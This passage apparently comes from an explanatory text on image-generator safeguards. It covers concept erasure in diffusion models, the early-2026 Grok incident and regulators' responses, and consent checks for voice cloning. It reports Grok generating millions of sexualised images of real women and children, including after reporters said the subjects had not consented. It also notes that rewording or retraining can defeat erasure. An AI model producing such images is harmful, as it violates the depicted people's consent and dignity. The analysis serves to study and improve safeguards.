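4. Calculate a target on the opposite side of the prediction without a prompt: $\epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_s - \epsilon_\varnothing)$, where $\eta$ sets the strength.
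5. Adjust the weights of the copy in training to bring its prediction for "nudity" closer to the target.

With the toy numbers and $\eta = 1$, the target is (0.2, 0.1) − (0, 0.2) = (0.2, −0.1). Before erasure, guidance at $w = 5$ gave (0.2, 1.1) for the prompt "nudity". If the prediction without a prompt stays the same, guidance now gives (0.2, −0.9), so the prompt pushes the picture away from nudity.

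Other methods map the unwanted concept to a chosen replacement. Researchers then check that pictures match the replacement instead of the original, and that other concepts look the same as before.

### How completely erasure works

The training in this example uses a single word, but users can describe nudity with many others. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that related prompts with different wording can bring an erased concept back. Adding reference pictures to the training covers more of the concept, but may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. Both points come from a paper that proposes a rival method, so its writers have a reason to stress these faults.

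*EMMA* (2025), a broader comparison, found the same problems when it tested five concept-erasure methods on objects, celebrities, art styles, sexual content and copyrighted material. The methods performed poorly on prompts that referred to the erased concept indirectly and on harmless concepts that looked similar to it. Some also made the generator's gender and ethnic bias worse.

Even ordinary objects are hard to erase. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that generators still produced couch-like and bear-like objects after "couch" and "teddy bear" were erased as part of a larger set. Its benchmark also tests narrower versions of a concept, since a generator that no longer produces a car for the prompt "car" may still produce one for "red car". The benchmark did not cover methods based on fine-tuning, which may have different side effects.

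As with unlearning in language models, further training can often bring an erased concept back. Erasure can make accidental nudity rarer but is weak protection against someone trying to produce it.

### The Grok images of early 2026

The largest known failure of image safeguards involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X could ask Grok's account there to alter a photo of a real person, and it would post the result publicly. From late December 2025, users flooded it with requests to undress women and children or pose them sexually.

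Requests for images surged after Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Estimates of how many of the images were sexualised depend on the definition. The New York Times used two AI models to examine 525,000 images, checked some by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 65%, or about three million, but its estimate also included sexualised images of men and children, and counted people in revealing clothing such as swimwear.

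The centre's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 found in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all these images as child sexual abuse material, but the centre's definition is broader than many legal ones.

X first limited image generation to paying users, on 8 January. The following week it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to DW. It also promised further blocks in places where such images are illegal.

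These changes greatly reduced the number of such images posted publicly but left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. A reporter for The Verge found that Grok still undressed him in photos on the app, the website and X's chatbot interface, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

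Nine Reuters reporters ran a larger test in January, using clothed photos of themselves and each other. They told Grok that the people in the photos had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

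In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. Reuters could not tell whether a change to Grok caused the later fall. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts every time, so other companies already had safeguards that blocked these requests. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

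In June, WIRED found that dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This shows a failure to remove images, but not necessarily that Grok was still making new ones.

### What regulators did

The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January into whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still pending in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

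Ofcom, the British regulator, had opened its own investigation into X on 12 January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in October, and the regulator had by then narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But it cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because British law does not cover that kind of generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

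Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that X and xAI had broken privacy law. According to Mondaq, the companies launched the image tool in July 2025 but did not complete its privacy assessment until March 2026. The commissioner recommended suspending Grok on X until better safeguards were in place. The companies disputed the findings, and the commissioner has no power to force them to comply, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

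In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California's ordered it to stop generating non-consensual explicit images.

The EU has since banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). The version negotiators provisionally agreed in May also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). A general-purpose generator could therefore break the law even if its maker never intended it to produce them. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help more than enforcing the existing ones.

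### Video and cloned voices

A video diffusion model removes noise from many frames together so that movement looks continuous. The same guidance and erasure methods apply, but checking the result is harder. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. If an image checker wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one frame in 21% of harmless clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors cluster and the real figure would be lower.

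A checker that looks at one frame at a time can also miss harm that depends on the order of the frames. A fabricated clip of a politician taking an envelope from a stranger could be damaging even if no single frame contains anything forbidden.

A voice-cloning system converts a short recording into a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice, then uses those numbers to read out any text in that voice. Text filters can miss fraud committed this way because the words themselves may be harmless. For example, a filter would not flag "Hi Gran, I've lost my phone, can you send me some money?", but a scammer could use a clone of a grandchild's voice to make the request convincing.

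A provider can therefore ask for proof of consent before cloning. It shows the user a new sentence to read aloud, converts that recording into numbers too, and compares the two lists, $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

For the example lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A low threshold may accept a sibling with a similar voice, while a high one may reject the right person when they have a cold. Asking the speaker to read a new sentence stops someone from replaying an old recording, but another cloning system could read the sentence aloud. A voice match also can't show which uses the speaker agreed to. For example, an actor who agreed to narrate an audiobook has not agreed to appear in an advertisement.

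Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required labels on deepfake images, video and audio, and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Labels can help viewers who might otherwise believe a fake, but they do much less for the person shown in a sexual deepfake, who is harmed even if everyone knows it is fake.
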